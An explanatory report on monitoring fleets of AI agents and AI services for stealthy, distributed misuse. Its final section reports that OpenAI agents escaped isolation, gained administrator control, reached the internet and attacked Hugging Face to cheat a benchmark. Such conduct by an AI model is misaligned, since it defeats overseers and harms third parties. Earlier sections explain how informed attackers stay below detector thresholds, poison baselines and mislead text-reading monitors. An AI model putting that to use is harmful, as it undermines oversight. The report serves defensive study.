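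Security specialists disagree about whether anomaly detection will work on agents. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. Three of them assessed which kinds of behaviour to monitor, and their answers favoured anomaly detection as the most practical method, mainly because it might catch threats that nobody has seen before. But an engineer who had worked on security detection described years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that". In that engineer's experience, human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. Such descriptions may be less useful against agents, which, according to another interviewee, increasingly write their own software for each job and so leave no common pattern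 to look for.

The three experts also distrusted timing as a signal, since an agent could easily imitate human working hours. They preferred to examine what agents produce, looking for work that goes far beyond the assigned task or great skill applied to a trivial target. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow measurement, but it is a judgement from three interviews, and nobody has tested it on a fleet of agents. Bollinger and colleagues list baselines for anomaly detection among the things researchers still have to build. Evidence is lacking partly because security teams generally don't record whether an attack involved AI.

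Official guidance offers little help. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover nine kinds of risk. The unpredictability of agents' behaviour was covered worst, averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale, where the researchers expected at least 2. A language model drafted the list of risks, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

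As of December 2026, no public figures appear to exist for the quantities that matter most to a fleet's operator: the correlation between agents' scores in a normal hour, how much their average score drifts from week to week, how much it jumps when the model changes, and how often a monitor of their total score raises false alarms over several months. AI companies may have measured these privately.

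An operator can easily estimate the correlation from records it probably keeps already. Dividing the variance of the hourly total by the sum of the individual agents' variances gives the bracket in the formula for correlated agents. If the example fleet's total had a standard deviation of 300 instead of 100, the bracket would be 9 and the average correlation about 0.0008. A week of hourly totals would give the standard deviation to within about 5%, if the hours were independent and no attack was under way.

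## What can still be guaranteed against someone who knows the detector?

An attacker who knows the baseline, the test and the alarm threshold can plan an attack that stays below the threshold. A detection rate measured on past attacks then doesn't guarantee the same rate in the future, because the next attack will be different. The operator can still offer a weaker guarantee, a limit on how much an attacker can do before an alarm becomes likely.

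### The square-root law

Suppose an attack raises each of *n* independent scores by *d*. Each score gives *d*²/2 of information, so the whole record gives

*I* = *nd*²/2

The attack's total effect on the scores is *nd*. Solving the first equation for *d* and multiplying by *n* gives

*nd* = √(2*In*)

An attacker who wants the evidence to stay equally weak as *n* grows has to hold *I* constant, so the total effect can grow only with the square root of *n*.

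A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows how weak the evidence is. If *α* is the probability of a false alarm and *β* the probability of missing the attack, then for every possible test of the record

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − √(*I*/2)

A test that ignores the data and guesses has false-alarm and miss probabilities that add up to 1. If the attacker holds *I* to 0.02, the sum is at least 0.9, so a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has at most a 15% chance of finding the attack. For bell-curve scores, the actual limit is about 7%.

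The example fleet produces 10 million scores in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. With *I* at 0.02, the hidden total is at most about 630 score units. The attack from the first section, in which 1,000 agents score 0.5 higher, adds that much in an hour and a quarter. If the attacker takes ten times as long, the limit only roughly triples, to about 2,000 units.

The operator can also use the law to work out what a monitor can catch. An attack that adds several times √*n*, the standard deviation of the sum, stands out. The last column of the table gives the total an attack would have to add for a plain test of the sum to detect it 99% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

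| Length of record | Hidden total with *I* at 0.02 | Total found 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 630 | 14,700 |
| 10,000 hours | 2,000 | 46,500 |
| 100,000 hours | 6,300 | 147,000 |

Two groups of researchers found this law in different fields. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied a sender who transmits a weak radio signal while an observer tries to tell it from noise. The information the observer gets from each reading grows with the square of the signal's power, so to stay hidden over *n* readings, the sender has to reduce the power in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of bits the sender can transmit is then proportional to √*n*.

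Bash and colleagues also proved that the sender can't exceed this limit, even against an observer who knows nothing about the signal's design and only measures average power. As *n* grows, a sender who tries either gets caught or sends a signal too weak for the receiver to decode without errors. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, worked out the exact constants.

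The other source is steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files such as photographs. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker asked how much someone can hide in a large set of images when an investigator pools the evidence from all of them. The safe amount grows only as the square root of the number of images. Spreading the message over every image is often not the best choice, so an attacker may not use every available agent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data within single images against four detectors, and the results followed the law closely.

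Bash and colleagues explain why the same law appears in both fields. When a distribution changes by a small amount *δ*, the information per observation is roughly proportional to *δ*², whatever the shape of the distribution. An attacker who halves the effect on each score therefore leaves a quarter of the evidence per score, and can alter four times as many scores for the same total evidence, which doubles the total effect.

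### When the limit disappears

The square-root law assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the true mean can drift by 0.05, as in the previous section, an attacker can add 0.05 to every score indefinitely. That comes to 500,000 units in 1,000 hours and 5 million in 10,000 hours, so the limit is proportional to time. Even a drift of 0.001 would allow 10,000 units in 1,000 hours and 100,000 in 10,000 hours.

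An attacker's allies can also make the baseline uncertain. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024) cites earlier work in which a "friendly jammer", who broadcasts interference, lets the sender hide more. But the paper itself shows that the square-root law still holds when the strength of a radio channel varies at random from one block of time to the next.

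The law also fails if the hidden activity leaves the measurements unchanged. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, distinguishes imperfect hiding methods, which obey the law, from perfect ones, whose capacity grows in proportion to the size of the file. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception, in which two parties who share a long enough key can hide messages at a constant rate in the timing of a queue. For AI agents, if a harmful request has exactly the same distribution of scores as a harmless one, it adds nothing to *nd*, and the attacker can repeat it without limit.

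### Steady harm and sudden harm

The law is most useful against harm that requires volume. Suppose someone needs a million requests to copy a model, and each raises a score by 0.1 units, for a total of 100,000. If the copying takes a year, the sum of the fleet's scores rises by more than ten standard deviations, and the operator is almost certain to notice. The attacker would have to spread the requests over about 21 years to have an even chance of escaping a test with a 1% false-alarm probability. That figure assumes the baseline stays constant throughout, and the copy would be worthless by the end anyway.

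Pooling scores doesn't help detect harm that takes just one or two acts. An agent that sends a secret key to an outsider, and scores 3 higher for that hour, adds 3 units to a total in which 630 can go unnoticed. It also has only about a 2% chance of crossing an individual threshold of 5. The operator therefore has to prevent such acts or catch them individually.

### Measuring the damage possible without an alarm

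*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) rates detectors for systems such as factories and power grids against an attacker who knows the detector completely and never triggers it. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against this attacker by definition, so the paper instead measures the most damage the attacker can do per unit of time and plots it against the average time between false alarms. Of two detectors with equally frequent false alarms, the better one permits less damage.

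The detectors they compared predict each sensor reading from a model of the equipment and check the gap between the two. Suppose the attacker has taken over a sensor and can report any value. If the alarm goes off when a single gap exceeds *τ*, the attacker can report a gap of *τ* at every step, for a total of *nτ* after *n* steps. Against a CUSUM with threshold *τ* and allowance *a*, the attacker can report one large gap and then only a gap of *a* per step, for a total of *τ* + *na*. The two values of *τ* generally differ, because the operator sets each one to give the same rate of false alarms.

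To apply the same calculation to the example fleet, suppose an attacker could dictate the hourly total and the operator accepted one false alarm every 31 days. A plain threshold of 300 would let the attacker add 300,000 units in 1,000 hours. A CUSUM with an allowance of 50 would let them add about 50,500. Both amounts grow in proportion to time. An extra test on the sum over the whole 1,000 hours, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would limit the attacker to about 7,400 units and restore the square-root growth. Real attackers could add less, because they don't control the other agents' scores, and random variation would often push the total over the threshold.

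Urbina and colleagues tested these ideas on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker tried to damage the equipment by lowering the water's pH below 5. A CUSUM with a simple model of the plant had caught every attack in an initial round of tests, but it failed to keep the pH above 5 against attackers who knew the detector. No detector could prevent the damage forever, but a better one gave the operator more time. With the most detailed model, the attacker needed more than five minutes to get below 5, compared with less than three for two simpler models.

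In another experiment, the attacker reported a false water level to make a tank overflow. When the detector checked each reading separately, an undetected attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. A CUSUM prevented spills with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure is rough because it is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

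The researchers also used recordings from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. CUSUM again limited an undetected attacker to smaller false readings than single-reading alarms did. Predicting one sensor's readings from those of another that normally moved with it further reduced the possible damage, if the attacker controlled only one of the two.

The design of the system can matter as well as the detector. In a simulated power grid, an attacker manipulated equipment to push the frequency away from 60 hertz. With a controller that corrected only the current error, the attacker could maintain a large deviation undetected. With a second controller that also corrected for accumulated past errors, the attacker had to stop eventually to remain undetected. The attacker could still cause a large temporary deviation, and a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can ruin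 generators. The second controller also gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings.

These guarantees require some measurement that the attacker can't falsify. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and every piece of equipment can send the detector readings that match its predictions while doing anything they like. An operator of AI agents has the same problem if the monitor relies on logs that the agents can edit. The operator also has no physical law for predicting normal behaviour, like the one linking a tank's level to its inflow and outflow.

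The measure still applies. If a monitor of outgoing data gives one false alarm a month and an informed attacker can take at most 2 gigabytes a day without an alarm, the operator can judge whether that is acceptable. The operator could not judge this from a 95% detection rate on last year's attacks.

### Poisoning the baseline

An attacker can also act while the detector is still learning what is normal, which is called *poisoning*. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied this on traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites.

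The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network. It subtracts those patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if too much remains. Because traffic changes, the detector relearns the patterns every week. An attacker who adds fluctuating traffic to one route during the learning week can make the detector treat large swings on that route as a normal pattern. If the attacker then floods that route, the detector subtracts much of the flood.

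Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes the experiments in detail. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one site increased this to 28% by raising the average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew all traffic in advance, which is impossible in practice, increased it to 38%.

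Slow poisoning needs less traffic at first. Rubinstein and colleagues reported a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks in which the added traffic grew by 5% a week. Removing everything the detector flags before it relearns is not enough protection, because each week's increase looks normal compared with the week before. Nelson ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic, partly because the detector often performed poorly from week to week on the real recordings even without an attacker.

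As a defence, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes replacing variance with a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort, such as the median distance from the median. Suppose the traffic on nine days is 96, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. The standard deviation is 2.7 and the median distance from the median is 2. If an attacker adds 40 to each of the last two days, the standard deviation rises to 19.7, but the median distance remains 2.

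Nelson found that the robust detector missed about half as many floods as the original for any given amount of added traffic. Without poisoning, the robust detector was very slightly worse. It was already better with 5% added traffic, and at more than 20% the original performed close to chance.

The comparison favours the robust detector in one respect, because the strongest poisoning method in the tests was designed to defeat ordinary PCA. Nelson notes that it was not optimised against the robust detector. An attacker who knew about that detector might do better, so the results don't establish a worst-case guarantee. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives the best possible poisoning attack on a different detector, and limits on the attack's effectiveness that depend on how much the attacker controls.

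The operator can calculate such a limit for the example fleet. Suppose 1,000 agents behave abnormally from the start to distort the baseline. They can move the fleet's mean score as far as they like, but they can't raise its median by more than about 0.14. With 100 agents, they can raise it by at most about 0.013. Using the median therefore limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, since an error of 0.05 in the mean was already enough to hide a large attack.

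Keeping an old baseline alongside the current one also helps. Records from before the attacker arrived can't be poisoned later, so a slow change that looks normal from week to week will still show up in a comparison with last year. The operator then has to work out whether the change is an attack or ordinary drift.

### Rate limits

The simplest defence that works even if the attacker knows every detail is a rate limit. If the system lets each agent contact at most 20 outside addresses a day, 100 participants can contact at most 2,000 a day, whatever their suspicion scores. This cap grows in proportion to time, so it is a weaker guarantee than the square-root law, but it doesn't depend on a baseline.

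An attacker can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. The operator can make this harder by limiting each verified customer instead, or the fleet's total use of a sensitive tool. When a single act is enough to cause the harm, such as releasing a secret key, the limit has to be zero unless a person approves the act. These limits also restrict legitimate users, so the operator has to set them above what normal work requires.

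### Random audits

In a random audit, the operator picks agents by lottery and investigates them thoroughly, however normal they look. If *k* of *N* agents belong to a campaign, the chance that *m* checks miss all of them is approximately

(1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

For a 95% chance of finding at least one participant, the operator needs about 3*N*/*k* checks, provided that number is a small share of the fleet. The table gives exact figures for the example fleet, assuming that the operator checks a different agent each time and always recognises a participant.

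| Agents taking part | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 100 | 294 | 448 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 3,689 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

These numbers don't depend on how much the campaign raises anyone's score. An operator who checks ten random agents an hour has a 95% chance of finding one of 100 participants within about 30 hours. A CUSUM on the fleet's total takes about 600 hours to detect the same 100 agents when each scores 0.1 higher. But if each random check takes 15 minutes, 30 hours of checks require about 74 hours of investigators' work. With only ten participants, a 95% chance of finding one requires nearly nine times as much work.

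The operator can publish the number of checks and the method of selection, and needs to keep only the result of each draw secret until the agent has acted. If the operator draws the names afterwards from records that agents can't alter, an attacker has no result to discover in advance.

Audits and rate limits together can guarantee a minimum chance of detecting any large campaign. If the operator checks 300 agents a day and limits every agent to 20 outside contacts a day, a campaign that makes more than 2,000 contacts in a day must involve more than 100 agents, so it has at least a 95% chance of being discovered that day. A campaign with three agents has about a 91% chance of escaping detection each day, but it can make only 60 contacts a day.

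The weak point is the assumption that a check always recognises a participant. If it does so only half the time, the operator needs about twice as many checks for a campaign of 100. If participants' records look completely harmless, the operator will find nothing by reading them one by one, however many they check. To catch an attack like the one Brown and colleagues built, an auditor would have to trace each innocent-looking subtask back to whoever assigned it and examine the other work from the same source. This is slower than reading one record and requires logs that connect the subtasks.

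## What have AI companies found by looking across accounts and sessions?

An investigator needs records from many accounts to trace innocent-looking requests to a common source. AI companies have such records, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several reports on what it found in its own. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were collecting answers for *distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on access from China.

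### What gave the campaigns away

MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. No single request had to look wrong. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which an ordinary customer might also want. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic describes several other signs:

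- The requests concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training a model, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools.
- DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work between them.
- DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods.
- Network addresses and other request metadata linked accounts to each company. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and at Moonshot it matched the public profiles of senior staff.

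The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to detect. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was running, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. A detector could look for many accounts switching at once. But ordinary customers also switch when a new model comes out, so the operator would first have to measure how quickly they usually switch.

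### How little each account sent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. In a June letter, Anthropic had already called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The table divides the reported traffic by the number of accounts, assuming the accounts shared it equally. The June figures come from Lawfare, and the others from Anthropic's September report.

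| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, according to the June letter | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Almost 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

An account that sends six requests a day would pass any sensible rate limit. The wording of Moonshot's requests was ordinary too, because they came from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Even 860 requests a day might not stand out, since a coding agent can send many while working on one task.

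Alibaba's requests had a more distinctive feature, a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Few honest customers would send exactly the same text, so once the text is known, a monitor can search for it with few false alarms. But attackers can change the text. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

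The Alibaba figures also raise doubts about how much Anthropic detected at first. The letter's total averages 640,000 exchanges a day up to 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled in intensity, or Anthropic missed much of it in the first count.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it acts, instead of banning accounts one by one. This would not stop a company from buying records of other people's conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts that resellers had saved from real users, so it didn't need to send Claude any requests of its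 own to get them.

### How far to trust these accounts

Neither of Anthropic's reports gives a false-alarm rate for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers the detectors flagged. The detection delay is also unknown. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but did not publish when the campaign began.

Anthropic is describing its own competitors, and it uses the campaigns to argue for US limits on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) also noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it trained its models on pirated books. Anthropic's account has some support from other companies. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February, according to Lawfare. Anthropic also says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

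After US agencies repeated the accusations in September, China's commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) for the Chinese state-owned Global Times. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when Chen and Zhang published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". These replies mainly address whether distillation is legitimate and what Anthropic's motives are, rather than whether its detectors identified the right accounts.

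### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic launched agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and it developed another tool to monitor them. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One click looks the same in both cases, but hundreds of sessions that only click suggest a click farm.

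In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain how they make such patterns visible:

1. A language model summarises each request and Claude's response. The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) as well as images, but the summary has only a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
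2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites typical interactions.
3. The model also rates how harmful the pattern is, so that reviewers know which reports to read. If a report looks serious, they check the interactions it cites and a random sample of others.

The model's instructions are to flag the known kinds of harm on a list and anything else that is clearly harmful. Because of the second part, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. A detector that counts events can't do this, because someone has to decide in advance what to count.

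Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not detection rates. For a user with 300 interactions, about 12 summaries would be too inaccurate to rely on. A click farm would still be obvious from the rest, but a single harmful act might be lost. Sumers and colleagues also compared the final harm ratings with human judgments but did not publish the results. Isak and Dressman found that compressing a user's history along a single dimension worked poorly, because noisy content could hide the relevant signal.

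Clio, an earlier Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues presented in December 2024, also summarises interactions but then clusters similar ones from many users. Sumers and colleagues use Clio for a broad view and hierarchical summarisation to examine individual users. If a click farm ran a low-rate attack using 5,000 accounts for a few clicks each, a report on any one user would reveal little, but Clio might show an unusually large cluster of similar requests.

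### An independent test

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarisation on a benchmark called CUAHarm. Agents based on nine models were given 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, and four models served as monitors. The monitors caught 77% of the tasks on average, and summarising improved this by up to 13%.

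Tian and colleagues call the 77% "accuracy", but it is only the share of harmful tasks that the monitors flagged. They report no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GPT-4o flagged about 81% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 72%. Without results on harmless tasks, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was better at recognising harm or just flagged more tasks of every kind.

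The monitors generally did worse when they saw only the agents' commands, without the task instruction or the agents' written reasoning. Copying a folder of pictures, for example, can be part of a normal backup or the first step in stealing them. The comparison is not exact, because the tests without reasoning left out tasks that an agent had refused immediately.

Each task was also a single job with a limit of 15 steps, so the 13% gain comes from summarising the steps of one job. It is weak evidence of how well the method would find a pattern spread over weeks of separate sessions.

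### Remembering one user's requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested detectors that remember a user's earlier requests. They wrote dangerous biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, then had a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly, but splitting them raised the success rate to 50.6%.

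A detector that judged the parts one at a time had an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than chance. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. The researchers then had a detector read a user's most recent requests together, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent.

Their improved version keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from each user, however old they are, and a language model judges them as a group. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained on the attack. The test was difficult because the harmless users also asked parts of biology questions, though ones that models are willing to answer. Ordinary customers would probably be easier to tell apart from attackers.

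Harmless requests can hide harmful ones by lowering a user's average score, a problem that also affects CUSUM. If one request in ten is harmful and scores 1 higher than normal, the average rises by only 0.1, which a CUSUM tuned for a rise of 1 is slow to detect. Keeping only the most suspicious requests partly solves this problem, but harmless filler still greatly increased the false-alarm rate of every detector that Brown and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that anyone who sends many requests will send some that look suspicious. If an innocent user's scores follow the standard bell curve, the highest 30 of 60 average about 0.8, but the highest 30 of 400 average about 1.9. An operator should therefore compare users who have sent similar numbers of requests.

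Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that monitors given earlier messages were better at detecting tasks split across messages than monitors given only the latest one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found the same with all nine models it compared. Access to the whole history raised the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.089. With Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968.

Those monitors also flagged 82% to 99% of matched conversations in which the model had refused to help. These flags might be useful to an operator looking for would-be attackers, but they are false alarms for one checking whether the model did anything harmful. Monitors that focused on the model's actions did better, as did two safety classifiers, but they still generally flagged 15% to 57% of the matched conversations before any evidence of harm had appeared, or 1.5 to 5.7 times the permitted rate. A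 monitor with a high AUROC can therefore still raise too many false alarms at the threshold an operator uses.

### Grouping requests across accounts

A record of one user's requests is little help if the attacker opens a new account for each part of the job. In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts to detect the distributed attack described in the first section. An ordinary monitor first scores each new request. Another model then turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.

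If the request looks suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related records together and decides whether to allow the request. The monitor compares each new request only with the centre of each cluster, because regrouping all the records every time, in the way Clio clusters past conversations, would be too slow. This adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

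The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests. The table compares their monitor with one that examines a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
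| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts, lower threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the lower threshold, clustering halved the false alarms for the same detection rate and detected attacks after about 30% fewer harmful turns. But even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table is high for a real service, which probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

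Clustering can speed up detection in the example fleet. A CUSUM on the fleet's total takes about 600 hours to detect 100 agents that each score 0.1 higher. Suppose the operator sorts the agents into 25 clusters of 400 by the meaning of their work, and all 100 participants fall in one cluster. That cluster's total rises by 10, which is half of its standard deviation of 20. With a separate CUSUM on each cluster and the same overall rate of false alarms, detection takes about 75 hours. Most of this advantage is lost if the participants spread evenly over four clusters, because each total then rises by only an eighth of a standard deviation and each detector needs about 840 hours on average.

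Six testers found this weakness during two months of attacks on the monitor, with access to its scores and cluster assignments. By renaming files or using different words for the same task, they could split an attack across neighbouring clusters and delay its detection. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor check several related clusters together. The tests also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, because attackers tried variations of the same trick from different accounts.

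### Reading and counting

Unlike a count of requests, a monitor that reads text can recognise when two differently worded requests serve the same purpose, and it can give reviewers a reason for an alarm. But an attacker can write text that misleads it. Some of the testers inserted fake approvals and safety ratings to make their requests look harmless. The monitor still caught 82% of those sessions but missed the other 18%. Misleading text doesn't affect a CUSUM that tracks only the number of requests, although an attacker can still keep that number low.

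The published results for text-reading monitors also lack the figures that change-point theory provides. A false-alarm rate per conversation doesn't show how often an operator will receive an alarm. At 10,000 harmless conversations a day, a rate of 1.47% produces 147 wrongful refusals daily, while the Berkeley login detector raised 12 false alarms in eight years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the login detector only had to notice an unusual period, while the monitor has to judge each conversation. An operator could combine the two methods by using a language model to score and group the requests, then a CUSUM or an e-detector to add up each group's scores. The average run length would then be known if the scores had a stable baseline.

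### Privacy and the view from one company

Monitors that read customers' text across sessions usually require the company to store it. Some customers have *zero data retention*, which means the company doesn't keep the content of their requests. Anthropic's September report describes a platform that used such a service while giving virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic learned more about the platform because its developers also used ordinary accounts. It banned the accounts it found, but the developers regained access within days, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that did not retain data. Counting requests or refusals would require less storage of sensitive text, but the metadata that exposed the copying campaigns can also be sensitive.

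Investigations can also expose private information about people who never chose to deal with the company. When Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's investigators saw surveillance records and passwords that were still in use. Sumers and colleagues limit access to summaries as strictly as access to the original conversations, and say that human review of traffic that no classifier has flagged could raise privacy concerns.

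Better access to one company's records does not help if most of the evidence is elsewhere. Anthropic describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 AI personas posed as real people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while other companies' models edited pictures and suggested replies for paid human staff. The deception was not visible in any single exchange with Claude. The virology platform sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse, so the most worrying requests never reached Anthropic.

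Companies can share network addresses and other signs of known attackers, as Anthropic says it does. They could also share their total scores. Suppose an attack is spread equally over four companies, each with a fleet like the example fleet. In standard deviations, the rise in the combined total is twice the rise in any one company's total, so by Lorden's formula the detection delay falls to about a quarter. The totals would contain no customer's text, but the companies would have to score requests in the same way and be willing to reveal how much traffic they have.

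## Which alarms went off when about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission?

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and testing runs began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. In July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alarms two weeks before the break-in and again six days before it. OpenAI let the tests continue the first time, and the second time it stopped them but restarted them within days.

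### Notes in a package store

The store, a program called Artifactory, lets agents install software without a direct internet connection. The agents shared one login, which also let them save files. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first saved a file there on April 20. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. By May 26, some had used information from the notes to reach the internet.

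The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of solving the tasks, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

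By then the messages were no longer a low-rate signal. Each agent sent an average of about 58 messages and files over five days, which might not stand out in one agent's record, but together the agents sent nearly 600 an hour.

### The signals and the responses

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
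| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The package store went down, and an alert followed | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's anomaly detection flagged the attack | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

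In a port sweep, a program checks many computers on a network to see which services are reachable. When responders investigated the June 27 sweep, they found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason, but port sweeps are a standard hacking technique, so the alert may have looked like agents taking a hacking test as intended.

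A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaw the agents had used and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the notes. Agents set up a new message board less than two days after testing resumed. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents during the weeks when the earlier board was available.

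Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted anomaly detector with first revealing the attack. The company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about 160 an hour, probably too few to stand out in the total traffic of a large hosting service, so the kind of action must have mattered more for detection than the number.

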